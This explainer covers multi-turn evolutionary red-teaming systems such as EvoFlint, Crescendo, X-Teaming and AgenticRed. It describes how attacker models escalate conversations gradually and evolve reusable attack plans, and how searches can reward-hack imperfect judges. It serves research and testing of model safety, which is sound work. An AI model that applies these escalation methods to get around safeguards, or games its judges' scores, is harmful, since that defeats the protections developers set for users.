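# Multi-turn evolutionary red-teaming agents and how human feedback improves them

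## Red teaming by conversation and the idea of evolving the attacker

In red teaming, people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail. A language model fails when its reply breaks a rule set by its developer or the business running it, such as by giving directions for making a weapon, encouraging self-harm, or offering a refund against the shop's policy. *AI security testing*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, counts simulated attacks on a model as one part of AI red teaming.

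A multi-turn evolutionary red-teaming agent automates this work. It holds whole adversarial conversations with a model, scores them, and creates new conversation strategies from the more promising ones. A strategy is a reusable plan for a conversation, general enough to use against many rules.

### Attacker, target and judge

Such a test usually involves three language models. The target is the model being tested, the attacker writes the tester's side of the conversation, and the judge scores the target's replies against a written rubric. For example, the target could be a film studio's chatbot that is allowed to discuss a film but not to reveal its ending. The attacker sends it questions, and the judge checks whether each answer reveals the ending.

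The choice of attacker matters because many models refuse to write hostile messages, even for a test. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Reinforce Labs, used a copy of Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT from which a third party had removed most of the tendency to refuse. Otherwise, some conversations would have ended when the attacker refused, which would have provided no information about the target. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because a success rate depends on the attacker, the target and the judge, Qiao and colleagues used the same attacker model for four of the rival methods they tested, but they did not try a second judge.

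### Two meanings of attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Per-attempt ASR is the share of conversations in which the target broke the rule. Per-behaviour ASR is the share of behaviours, meaning forbidden results on a test list, that the tester obtained at least once.

Suppose the studio's chatbot must not reveal the endings of ten films. A tester holds five conversations about each film, and the chatbot reveals the ending in eight of the fifty conversations, spread over six films. The ASR per attempt is 8/50, or 16%, while the ASR per behaviour is 6/10, or 60%.

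The gap widens with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.16, five attempts give 58% and twenty give 97%. The rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts if some endings are harder to extract than others, and it can rise faster if the tester learns between attempts. A rate per behaviour therefore means little without the number of attempts behind it.

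Both senses of ASR occur in the work on Flint and EvoFlint, the two Reinforce Labs products with the fullest public record of this approach. During EvoFlint's search, Qiao and colleagues compute ASR per attempt, as the fraction of a strategy's trial conversations that end in any violation. Their headline figure, a mean of 72.1% over four target models, is instead the share of behaviours the system broke, out of 159 items from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. It also uses a stricter threshold, since an item counts as broken only when the judge gives its top score. For Flint, Meena counts conversations in *How Centific annotations strengthen Flint's automated evaluation for responsible AI*, named for the data company that supplies Flint's human reviewers. Her percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the EvoFlint headline figure.

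### Why a model that refuses a request may give way in conversation

A film studio's chatbot refuses to say how a film ends when a user asks outright. A more patient user asks about the director's themes, then which actors were on set for the last day of shooting, then whether the costume department had to find mourning clothes. This user never asks for the ending, but after the third answer knows that somebody dies and has a short list of who it might be.

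Part of the explanation is that the violation is spread across messages that are each harmless alone, so a check that looks at one message at a time passes all of them. *Helpful to a Fault* (Tarun, Mandal and colleagues) describes the same weakness in tool-using AI agents. Adversaries split a harmful goal into steps that look benign, while the common single-message benchmarks measure only whether the agent refuses immediately. The chatbot also writes each reply with its earlier replies in its context. Once it has described the last day of shooting, it has a precedent for describing a little more of it. Crescendo, a well-known method, cites the model's previous answers to justify the next step.

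A tester can also learn from refusals. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li separated this effect from the other two. In their benchmark of 21 scenarios, the attacker sees all the defender's earlier responses and adapts to them, but the defender has no memory of earlier messages, so no precedent can build up on its side. When they scored only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0 and 1%, so a test limited to that turn would have found almost no weakness.

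In a talk abstract for the *6th Workshop on Integrity in Social Networks and Media*, Das Sarma (2026), the founder and chief executive of Reinforce Labs, reports from commercial testing that the target model alternates between refusing and complying during successful conversations. He infers that the model applies its rules to each turn separately and does not track the user's aim across the conversation. On this account, refusing a request does not make the model more cautious in the turns that follow. The inference is plausible, but the abstract gives no figures to support it.

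Single-message tests miss more on some models than on others. Qiao and colleagues write that frontier models are now largely robust to single-turn attacks. Their results support this for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, where each of three single-prompt methods succeeded on fewer than a tenth of the behaviours, but not for the older GPT-4o, where two of the three succeeded on more than half. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco ran single-turn and multi-turn tests on a set of closed models and found that the two tests together ranked the models differently from either test alone, so a buyer who compares models by single-prompt scores may pick the wrong one.

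### Breeding strategies

Finding good strategies systematically is harder than improvising one patient conversation when nobody can say in advance which strategies will work on a given target. Evolutionary search is one way to find them. It needs a population of candidate solutions, a way to score them (the score is called fitness), a rule for selecting parents, and a way to produce varied offspring.

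A tester might begin with four strategies against the studio's chatbot and try each in five conversations. The judge scores each conversation from 0, if the chatbot reveals nothing, to 1, if it reveals the whole ending. The numbers below are invented.

| Strategy | Scores in five conversations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the direct question | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 |
| Discuss the film's themes | 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0.2 |
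| Discuss how the crew shot it | 0.6, 0, 1, 0, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Compare it with other films | 0, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.1 |

Selection keeps the two best strategies, themes and shooting, and discards the others. Variation then produces two new ones. For mutation, the tester alters the shooting strategy so that it reaches the final scene later, since the chatbot tended to refuse when the subject came up early. For crossover, the tester builds a strategy that opens with themes and moves on to the shoot. The second generation consists of the two parents and these two offspring. The tester tries each offspring in five new conversations, and their mean scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so they become the parents of the third generation.

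Partial scores helped the tester choose between strategies. If the judge had recorded only full revelations, three of the four original strategies would have tied at zero, and the tester would have had no reason to prefer themes to rewording.

Older evolutionary computing varied candidates at random, for example by flipping a bit or slightly changing a number. Random edits to a conversation plan mostly produce nonsense, so EvoFlint has a language model write the mutations and crossovers. Qiao and colleagues take this approach from AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that evolved computer programs in the same way. EvoFlint's search ran for five generations in each of six risk categories, with 15 new candidates per generation and three trial conversations per candidate, for a total of about 1,350 conversations per target model before any final test.

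Plain evolution is known to lose diversity. In the film example, every surviving strategy would be a relative of the one about the shoot by the third or fourth generation. Qiao and colleagues warn that selecting on success rate alone produces fifty variants of the same trick. These variants are of little use to a tester, because the studio can quickly block them all by forbidding any talk of the last day of shooting, while a quite different route to the ending remains open and unrecorded.

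Quality-diversity search looks for many different good solutions, so a strategy has to beat only others of its own kind to earn a place in the archive, the stored collection from which the search draws its parents. In the film example, the strategy of comparing films would keep its place with a mean of 0.1, because nothing else of that kind does better. The search therefore continues to use conversations on mediocre strategies, but it gives the tester a list of distinct weaknesses. Mediocre strategies also sometimes lead to better ones, because a weak idea may contain the one move that a strong idea lacks. The designer chooses how to decide which strategies are of the same kind. MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015) sorts solutions into the cells of a fixed grid, while the older novelty search with local competition (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) measures how far each solution lies from its nearest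 neighbours. EvoFlint uses both methods.

### From human testers to evolved conversations

Human red teams came before automated ones and are still at work. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A Forbes profile of the company, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, reports that about 15,000 security specialists use the platform, and that one of them entered more than 1,000 challenges in under a year and earned $10,000. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, on what these people do, so its automated testing still relies on human testers.

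Qiao and colleagues trace automated red teaming to 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* and established the practice of having one model attack another. The next methods focused on improving a single message. GCG, from 2023, computes a string of characters to append to a request, but it needs access to the target's internals. PAIR and TAP had removed that requirement by 2024. In PAIR, an attacker model drafts a prompt and revises it in response to the target's refusal. TAP explores several revisions at once, as branches of a tree, and prunes the poor ones. Both methods produce a single prompt, although their many rounds of revision make them look conversational.

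Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan released in April 2024, moved the attack into the conversation itself, starting innocently and escalating gradually. ActorAttack, from later that year, approaches the forbidden topic through a role that the attacker plays. Each method is essentially a single template, however well it works.

Evolutionary methods entered red teaming separately. Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, applied the MAP-Elites algorithm to adversarial prompts and sorted them in a grid by risk category and attack style. The grid showed where a model was weak and in how many ways, but each entry was a single prompt rather than a conversation.

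*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, April 2025) uses several cooperating models to plan a conversation, carry it out, check progress and refine the wording. The researchers also used the results for defence by building a training set called XGuard-Train. Models they trained on a 14,000-item subset resisted multi-turn attacks 28.3% better than models trained on an earlier dataset, with little loss of general ability. However, X-Teaming makes new plans for every behaviour and keeps no lasting library of what worked.

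EvoFlint combines the two lines of work. It keeps an archive of plans for whole conversations and evolves those plans. Qiao and colleagues call it the first quality-diversity system for multi-turn red teaming, though similar systems appear in this field every few months.

### Flint and EvoFlint

The names invite the assumption that EvoFlint is simply the published account of Flint. The public record does not support that.

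Flint, the commercial product, is an automated service that stress-tests chatbots by simulating persistent users who adapt as they go. This description comes from Meena, who writes for Reinforce Labs' partner. Her article focuses on what happens once the conversations exist and doesn't explain Flint's architecture, for which she refers readers to a launch post by Reinforce Labs. Centific's *FLINT Benchmark*, a test suite with the same name, lists "Reinforce Labs Flint" as one of several attack methods, alongside Crescendo.

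Das Sarma describes Flint as having an outer loop that evolves multi-turn strategies and keeps a quality-diversity archive, much as EvoFlint does. An inner loop chooses changes to the attack turn by turn with the help of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. BeliefNet, one of the system's components, estimates the target's state as the conversation proceeds. The system then looks up a pattern it has met before or, if the situation is unfamiliar, uses a neural network to decide. He also says that the strategies can go beyond text.

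The EvoFlint paper describes none of these internal mechanisms. Its attacker model improvises within each phase of a written plan, and every test is in text. Das Sarma is a co-author of that paper, yet his abstract does not mention EvoFlint. Flint and EvoFlint probably share an evolutionary core but differ in the components around it. It would therefore be a mistake to credit Flint with EvoFlint's benchmark results, or EvoFlint with the gains that Meena reports from human annotation of Flint's conversations.

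Reinforce Labs also uses EvoFlint commercially. On its page *See how your model breaks across a conversation, not one prompt*, the company invites developers to submit an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. It runs the attacks on its own computers for a few hours and emails back a score for each safety policy, along with the conversations.

The same page advertises the method as "published at KDD 2026", a large data-mining conference. The venue is a workshop on integrity in social media, held alongside the conference with its own programme committee and peer review. An earlier call for papers, *Integrity2026*, listed Reinforce Labs' founder (as "Anish Das Sharma") among the workshop's organisers and specified single-blind review, in which the reviewers know who wrote each paper. The workshop's later page lists him as an invited speaker and panellist but not as an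 organiser. There is no sign that anyone broke a rule, but acceptance at this workshop supports the paper's figures less strongly than a replication by people with no stake in the product would.

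## How a conversation strategy is represented, run and varied

EvoFlint, by Qiao and colleagues, evolves plans for conversations. Each plan is an ordered list of phases. A phase has an objective in ordinary language and a turn budget, which limits how many messages the attacker may send in that phase. It can also include a note on how to move to the next phase. The attacker model improvises within these limits and chooses all the wording.

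A plan for the film studio's chatbot might look like this:

| Phase | Objective | Turn budget | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the chatbot to discuss the film's themes | 2 | It has named a theme |
| 2 | Get it to describe how the crew shot the film | 4 | It has described one location |
| 3 | Find out which characters appear in the final scene | 3 | End of plan |

The search can change everything in this table, including the number and order of phases. EvoFlint doesn't require a standard list of phases. A plan also has blanks for the attacker's persona, the framing and the topic, which stay empty until EvoFlint applies the plan to a particular behaviour.

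Qiao and colleagues chose phases as a compromise between a single prompt and a full script. A single prompt, such as an instruction to reach the ending by talking about the shoot, is easy to edit, but it leaves the attacker so much freedom that the attacker drifts from the strategy. The score then depends largely on what the attacker improvised, and editing the prompt may change the conversation little.

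A full script is too rigid. If its fifth line asks about a hospital corridor that the chatbot mentioned in its fourth reply, mutating the third line may prevent the corridor from coming up, and the rest of the script would no longer make sense. Qiao and colleagues add that targets can easily detect scripted dialogue. With phases, a model can replace one part of a plan and keep the others, because the attacker finds new wording each time. This reasoning is sensible, but Qiao and colleagues did not evolve prompts or scripts in an otherwise identical system, so their results do not show how much the phases contribute.

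### One evaluation from start to finish

Before a conversation starts, a language model fits the plan to one behaviour by filling in the blanks, a step that Qiao and colleagues call rendering. For a heist film, the attacker might pose as a student of stunt work, and phase 2 would be about car chases. For a courtroom drama, phase 2 might be about the set builders.

One plan can therefore be used for every behaviour on the list, and the search needs to find it only once. Qiao and colleagues attribute EvoFlint's lead over its rivals to this reuse, which X-Teaming, the strongest rival, lacks. However, the two systems differ in many other ways, and Qiao and colleagues did not test a version of EvoFlint that discarded its plans after each behaviour.

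The attacker then writes its first message and the target replies. For each later message, the attacker receives the current phase's objective, the conversation so far and the note on moving on. A phase ends when the attacker has met the objective or used up the budget. EvoFlint then rebuilds the attacker's context, the text the model works from, and adds a short summary of what the target has revealed. Without the summary, the attacker might plan around only the last few messages.

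The judge scores each reply as it arrives, and those scores determine the plan's fitness. EvoFlint ends the conversation early if the target clearly produces the forbidden result or refuses three times in a row. Otherwise the conversation runs to the end of the plan, up to a limit of ten turns.

With the plan above, the chatbot might name forgiveness as a theme in its second reply, which moves the attacker to phase 2. By turn 5 the chatbot has described a week of filming in a hospital corridor, so the attacker moves on with one turn of that phase unused and asks who appears in the final scene. The chatbot refuses at turns 6, 7 and 8, and the run stops. The attacker has not learnt the ending, but the mention of the hospital is a partial leak, so the conversation is a near-miss.

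The three-refusal rule saves money on unsuccessful plans by ending a conversation after three consecutive refusals. If every conversation in a full search ran to ten turns, the target would write about 13,500 replies, and the judge would score each one. One helpful reply resets the counter, so a conversation can continue when the target alternates between refusing and complying, a pattern Das Sarma reports. However, the search misses any plan that would have succeeded after a third consecutive refusal, and Qiao and colleagues report no runs with a higher limit.

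### Four ways to make a new plan

EvoFlint makes new plans with four operators. By default, targeted mutation and unconstrained mutation each produce 35% of new plans, crossover produces 20%, and genesis, which invents plans from scratch, produces 10%. The Gemma model that plays the attacker also writes the new plans.

For targeted mutation, the model receives a parent plan, its scores and the full transcript of a conversation. It diagnoses where the conversation went wrong and revises the plan. In the example, the transcript shows that the chatbot talked freely about the hospital corridor but began to refuse when the attacker mentioned the final scene. The revised plan keeps the first two phases and changes the third phase's objective to finding out which actors worked on the corridor set.

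In unconstrained mutation, the model is given a parent plan without the scores or transcript and writes a creative variation. The new plan might open with the shoot and ask about the costume department instead of discussing themes. This mutation is less likely to repair a known fault, but Qiao and colleagues include it to keep the search from focusing too narrowly on the most recent failure.

Crossover combines two parent plans. A second plan might compare the film with others by the same director, and its best phase might get the chatbot to rank their endings from happiest to saddest. The model can replace the failed third phase of the shooting plan with that phase and rewrite the transition so that a remark about the mood of the hospital scenes leads to the ranking. Such exchanges are practical because each phase has its own objective, whereas prompts have no obvious place to cut.

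In genesis, the model writes a plan without a parent, using the risk category, here film endings, and sometimes lessons from earlier conversations with the target. It might approach the ending through the soundtrack, asking which piece of music closes the film and why the composer wrote it in a minor key. Mutation and crossover would rarely produce that idea if no plan in the archive mentioned music.

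A model writes seed plans, based on published attack patterns, as parents for the first generation. Without these seed plans, according to Qiao and colleagues, the search spends its first several generations rediscovering those patterns.

### The evidence for transcripts and operator shares

Qiao and colleagues write that the raw transcripts are essential because a summary leaves out the textual cues that the model uses to diagnose a failure. In the film example, a summary might record that the chatbot refused throughout phase 3 but omit that the words "final scene" triggered the refusals. Qiao and colleagues also write that the exact split among the four operators is not essential.

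An ablation, in which researchers remove or replace one component and rerun the system, could test both claims. They could run the same search once with transcripts and once with summaries, and try several splits for the shares. Qiao and colleagues report neither experiment, and they don't compare the model's edits with random or template-based ones. All of this may well be right, and it may rest on trials during development, but without these comparisons it remains the developers' advice.

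### Smaller and larger units of evolution

Other groups have published ablations, but their systems evolve something other than a conversation plan. *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) evolves the smallest unit, a single prompt, which it mutates and returns to a large collection. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues at Meta, 2026) improves the opening message of a conversation and then extends the conversation.

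*AUTORISE*, by Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri at Microsoft (2026), and *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), evolve computer programs that write attacks. The second paper calls its system EvoSynth. *AGENTICRED*, by Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), evolves the largest unit, the code of a complete red-teaming system with its own procedure for drafting, testing and revising prompts.

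| System | What the search can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| NAAMSE, Pai and colleagues | The text of a prompt | The mutation techniques, the rule for choosing among them, the judges |
| FERRET, Mehrabi and colleagues | The opening message, and the technique used at each later turn | The safety policies, the starting list of techniques, the number of turns |
| EvoFlint, Qiao and colleagues | The number, order, objectives and budgets of the phases | The operators, the rendering step, the stopping rules |
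| AutoRISE, Gautam and colleagues | Anything in one program file that generates prompts | The available targets, the judges, the scoring formula, the time per run |
| EvoSynth, Chen and colleagues | The approach, and the code that composes the opening message | The roles of its four agents, the judge |
| AgenticRed, Yuan and colleagues | The whole procedure for producing an attack | The attacker model, the target, the judge, the functions for querying them |

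The reported success rates of these systems are a poor guide to which unit works best. Chen and colleagues measured X-Teaming at 96.0% on GPT-4o, while Qiao and colleagues measured it at 62.3% on the same target, although both groups used HarmBench and counted only the judge's top score as a success. Qiao and colleagues ran X-Teaming with their own Gemma attacker, which may explain part of the gap. Comparisons within a paper, where the researchers change one component at a time, are more informative.

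### Prompts and conversation openers

NAAMSE draws on more than 128,000 adversarial prompts and 50,000 harmless ones, grouped by meaning. The last prompt's score, from 0 to 100, determines the next step. Below 50, the search jumps to a different group. From 50 to 80, it tries similar prompts, and from 80 upwards, it rewrites the prompt with one of its mutation techniques. After a perfect score, it moves elsewhere because the score can't go any higher. With the film chatbot, a question about costumes that scored 60 would lead to related questions about props, and the search would rewrite a question that scored 85.

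Pai and colleagues ran an ablation with three versions of the system for ten steps each. The full system averaged 79.8, mutation alone 54.8, and exploration without mutation 42.9. Mutation alone kept reworking the same weak prompt, while exploration alone found strong prompts but moved on without developing them.

This pattern fits EvoFlint's mixture of local edits and occasional fresh starts, but it does not show whether 10% or 20% is better for genesis. The evidence is also weak, because each average comes from a single run and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, served as target, judge and mutator. In the full system's run, two of the nine choices after the first step did not follow the stated rule.

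FERRET logs the openers it has tried and whether each succeeded. The attacker receives a sample from this log and writes a new opener, which FERRET extends into a conversation. In the experiments, conversations lasted three turns and could include images. At each turn, the attacker picks a technique from a list or invents one.

The judge scores an opener only on the target's first reply. It would therefore log a question about the film's themes as a failure, even if that question led the target to reveal the ending two turns later. EvoFlint scores the whole conversation, so it can credit an opener for what happens in later turns.

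Mehrabi and colleagues compared FERRET with GOAT, an earlier multi-turn attacker that starts from a given goal and does not improve its openers. Over 3,900 conversations per target, FERRET's ASR per conversation was 21.7% on Meta's Llama Maverick, against 18.1% for GOAT. The gap was similar on GPT-4o (18.7% against 15.2%) and smaller on Claude Haiku (15.3% against 13.8%). Limiting FERRET to a single turn on Maverick lowered its rate to 13.7%, a drop larger than its lead over GOAT. Human reviewers labelled 1,000 of the Maverick conversations and found violations in 27.4%, somewhat more than the automatic judge had found overall.

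FERRET also tested which past openers to give the attacker. The ASR on Maverick was 33.0% with successes only, 21.7% with a random mixture of successes and failures, and 16.2% with failures only. This result may not apply to EvoFlint's targeted mutation, which often works from failed conversations, because EvoFlint's mutator receives the target's replies. FERRET's log holds only the opener and its mark, so its attacker cannot tell from a failure what the target objected to. The result fits the claim that raw transcripts matter but does not test it.

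### Programs that write attacks

In AutoRISE, a coding agent, Claude Code, edits a single file that generates one-message attacks. In each cycle, it studies detailed results from the previous run, forms a hypothesis about what helped or hurt, and changes the code. A separate program then runs the new version for five minutes, and the edit stays only if the overall score rises. The agent may not alter the judges or the scoring formula, so it cannot improve its score by making the judges more lenient. The search is simpler than EvoFlint's because it has one line of descent and no crossover.

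Gautam and colleagues tested how much the freedom to edit matters by running three versions for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1, all starting with the same nine attack techniques. The rates are per attempt.

| What the agent could edit | Mean ASR, cycles 18–30 | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only, such as how often to use each technique | 46% | 55% |
| Numbers, plus new techniques described in words | 64% | 83% |
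| The whole program | 79% | 85% |

The middle version is the closest to EvoFlint, which also writes strategies in words and keeps the rest of the system fixed. Its late average was 15 points below the unrestricted version's, but its best cycle came within two points. A tester who keeps only the best version would therefore lose little by working in words, but one who needs a steady supply of new attacks would lose more. With full access, the agent wrote code that combined several techniques and chose among them based on the type of harm. These figures come from one target, and Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage could grow or shrink on a stronger one.

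Their two main runs suggest that the value of inventing new techniques depends on the target. Against four moderately robust models, three of the original nine techniques produced 90% of the successes. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the original techniques stalled at 1 to 2%, and two techniques the agent invented produced 97% of the successes. If EvoFlint behaves similarly, a 10% share for genesis could be ample against an easy target but too little against a hard one. That would qualify the claim that the exact shares are unimportant.

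The attacks from the first run also worked on models outside the search. A selection of 200 prompts, sent unchanged to five such models, succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 23.0% for the best existing prompt collection. The 200 prompts succeeded 88% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of one of the models in the search, but only 3% of the time on GPT-5.2.

EvoSynth writes its programs for one behaviour at a time. One agent chooses an approach, a second writes a program that composes the opening message, and a third selects a program and conducts the conversation. After a failure, a coordinator decides whether to revise the approach or the code. The code-writing agent works from the judge's verdict and the target's reply, much as EvoFlint's mutator works from a transcript. EvoSynth stores its programs for later use, and it used a fifth of them on more than 80%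 of the behaviours.

Chen and colleagues report that EvoSynth elicited an average of 95.9% of HarmBench behaviours across seven target models, with up to 180 queries to the target per behaviour. They then replaced each agent in turn with a simpler substitute. Replacing the code-writing agent reduced the average most, to 68.1%, followed by replacing the coordinator, which reduced it to 84.6%. Code-writing is therefore central to EvoSynth, but the experiment is weaker evidence on whether code beats written plans in general, because the rest of EvoSynth is designed to choose and run programs.

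### Whole red-teaming systems

AgenticRed gives the model that designs the attacks the most freedom. GPT-5 wrote complete programs that turn a forbidden request into a one-message attack. In each of ten generations it proposed three programs, and Yuan and colleagues tested each on 16 behaviours. They then tested the best of the three on 50 behaviours and added it to the archive. The final programs succeeded on 96% of HarmBench behaviours against Llama-2-7B, 98% against Llama-3-8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B, all small open-weight models. One of the most successful programs ran its own evolutionary search, selecting the best prompts and then crossing and mutating them.

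These results depended heavily on the designer. When Yuan and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, an older model, as the designer, the search improved only marginally on its starting systems and did not match the best existing methods. They observed that DeepSeek-R1's designs made much less use of ideas from earlier red-teaming research. They call it an alternative designer and do not describe it as weaker, and the comparison cannot show whether the difference came from general ability or from knowledge of that research. In a cruder trial with GPT-3.5 as the designer, no new system exceeded 2% on Llama-2-7B, but those systems also could not query the target or the judge.

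The starting material also mattered. Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two hand-made systems from the initial archive but left GPT-5 the tools to rebuild it. GPT-5 reinvented the basic mechanism by the second generation, but the search struggled to improve after that. This gives some support to EvoFlint's use of seed plans based on published attacks. Selection had a smaller effect. The best score was 6% lower with one proposal per generation instead of three.

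EvoFlint's mutator is a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and Qiao and colleagues report no trial of any other. A model of this size may be good enough, because editing a plan of a few phases is easier than programming an attack system. But if the quality of a conversation plan depends on the model that writes it, as the DeepSeek-R1 result showed for AgenticRed's programs, a stronger mutator could find better plans with the same number of test conversations.

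## Scoring a conversation when most attempts fail

On a robust target, a yes-or-no score for each conversation gives nearly every strategy the same result, so evolutionary search has little basis for choosing among them. EvoFlint tries each strategy in three conversations. A strategy that makes the film studio's chatbot reveal an ending in 5% of conversations will fail all three with probability 0.95³, or 86%, so the tester can rarely distinguish it from a strategy that never works. Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one at the usual standards (5% significance, 80% power) would take about 430 conversations per strategy.

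Partial scores can break such ties, so Qiao and colleagues score how far the target gave way as well as how often it broke the rule.

### The two fitness values

The judge grades every reply on a five-point rubric, and EvoFlint rescales the grades to a 0–1 scale (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, if the steps are equal). EvoFlint then calculates two fitness values for each strategy. The first is its ASR per attempt, counting any violation as a success. The second is its peak severity, the highest grade any reply received in any of its trials.

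The table shows four invented strategies with three conversations each. In this example, a violation starts at 0.75.

| Strategy | Highest grade in each conversation | ASR | Peak severity | Mean of the highest grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| D | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Strategy A never produced a violation, but it once got the chatbot to mention the hospital where the last scene takes place. Strategy C usually got the chatbot to reveal that a main character dies, but not which one. Strategy D obtained the whole ending once and very little the rest of the time.

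C and D both have a mean of 0.5, so a single average would hide the difference between them. Qiao and colleagues keep the two values separate because a strategy that reliably produces hedged violations poses a different problem from one that rarely works but produces the worst possible reply when it does.

They also argue that peak severity makes a separate score for turn-by-turn progress unnecessary. Peak severity captures near-misses, but not when they happen. A chatbot that gives a hint at turn 2 and then refuses everything gets the same peak as one that moves steadily towards the ending and gives that hint at turn 10, though the second conversation is probably the better one to develop.

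### Ranking strategies on two scores

EvoFlint uses Pareto dominance to compare strategies on the two scores. One strategy beats another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The four strategies' (ASR, peak) scores are A (0, 0.5), B (0, 0), C (0.67, 0.75) and D (0.33, 1.0). A and B both failed in every conversation, but A beats B because it has the higher peak. C and D each beat A on both scores. Neither C nor D beats the other, since C has the higher ASR and D has the higher peak.

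NSGA-II, an algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002, turns these comparisons into a ranking. The strategies that no other strategy beats form the first group, called a front. The algorithm then sets them aside and repeats the procedure with the rest. Here the first front contains C and D, the second A, and the third B.

Within a front, NSGA-II ranks strategies higher if they have a larger crowding distance, which measures how far a strategy's scores lie from those of its neighbours. This helps preserve different trade-offs, but it can do little to separate strategies with identical scores. Such ties are likely after only three trials. With three trials and the grades and threshold in the example, only nine pairs of ASR and peak are possible.

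Qiao and colleagues note that testers could add further objectives, such as stealth or using few turns, and say that the ranking scales naturally. The ranking can still be calculated, but each extra objective makes it harder for one strategy to beat another, because the winner has to be at least as good on every objective. With many objectives, most of the population can end up in the first front, where the ranking no longer guides the search.

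### Different thresholds for the search and the headline result

EvoFlint's headline ASR counts only top grades, so D would count towards it but C would not, even though C has the highest ASR during the search.

A more lenient search is reasonable because C may need only one better phase to obtain the full ending. However, Qiao and colleagues describe the search threshold only as "any policy violation", without saying at which grade a violation starts.

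### How one wrong grade can mislead the search

Peak severity is a maximum, so a single mistake by the judge can determine it. Suppose the judge grades 2% of replies too high, independently, and a strategy runs for three trials of ten turns. The chance that at least one of the 30 grades is too high is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

Suppose a risk category has 15 new candidates and only one obtains a real partial leak. About six of the other fourteen would have a false peak, so roughly seven strategies would look promising, most of them worthless. If the judge also wrongly gave one of B's refusals a top grade for revealing the whole ending, B would have the same scores as D, (0.33, 1.0), and would move from the last front to the first.

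The risk of a false peak grows with the length of the conversation. If the target refuses three times at the start of each trial, EvoFlint stops after nine replies in total, and the risk is 17%. If a strategy keeps the target chatting harmlessly for all 30 turns, the risk is 45%. The peak score therefore unfairly favors strategies that produce long, harmless conversations.

Independent errors mainly waste conversations, because a plan that scores well by chance doesn't pass that advantage on to the next generation. Systematic errors do more harm. Suppose the chatbot sometimes invents an ending when a user asks it to speculate, and the judge, which has no information about the film, scores the invention as a real leak. Any plan that asks for speculation will score well repeatedly. Mutation and crossover will copy the phase that asks for it, and after a few generations the archive may be full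 of plans that don't produce real leaks.

This can happen without any intention to deceive the judge, because selection keeps whatever scores well. AgenticRed's search uses the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to decide whether a reply fulfils a harmful request. Yuan and colleagues note that the classifier occasionally counts harmless replies as harmful and is therefore open to reward hacking, meaning that a search can raise its score without achieving its purpose. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how researchers compare success rates, cites evidence that commonly used judges wrongly count certain hallucinated replies as successes.

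*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, drawing on 6,642 human labels. It measured how well a judge called JailJudge separated harmful from harmless replies by Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. JailJudge scored 0.64 on replies to the original GCG attack, which does not use a judge's scores, and 0.48 on replies to GCG-REINFORCE, which uses them to improve its prompts. Across the attacks tracked, human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as optimisation went on.

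These attacks improve single prompts and were tested on open-weight models, so the numbers may not apply to EvoFlint. The mechanism should still apply, because EvoFlint also selects on a judge's scores. It uses the same GPT-4o judge for the search and the final test, so any weakness in the judge that the search exploits would also raise the headline figure.

### What the agreement figures measure

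Qiao and colleagues cite two figures from earlier work to support their GPT-4o judge. The X-Teaming researchers found that the judge agreed with HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time, and HarmBench's developers found that their classifier agreed with people 93.2% of the time. Neither figure directly compares the judge with people.

The two figures give only a range for that comparison. If both came from the same replies, with a yes-or-no label for each, the judge would disagree with people on at least 15.5 − 6.8 = 8.7% of them and at most 15.5 + 6.8 = 22.3%, which means it would agree with people on 78% to 91%. The figures come from different samples, so this range is only a rough guide.

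A larger problem is that agreement depends on what share of the replies are successful attacks. Yuan and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier agreed with the majority view of five people on 88.5% of 200 replies. Their published rates imply that people counted 148 replies as successful attacks and 52 as failures. The classifier wrongly counted 13 of those 52 failures as successes, a false-positive rate of 25%. Even so, 91% of the replies it flagged were real successes, because successes were so common in the sample.

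Suppose the classifier had the same error rates on a robust target, where only 50 of 1,000 conversations succeeded. It would find about 47 of the successes but also flag about 238 of the 950 failures, so only about one flagged conversation in six would be a real success. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many failures on a robust target are flat refusals, which are easy to recognise. Still, a judge that looks reliable on a sample full of successes can misdirect a search in which successes are rare.

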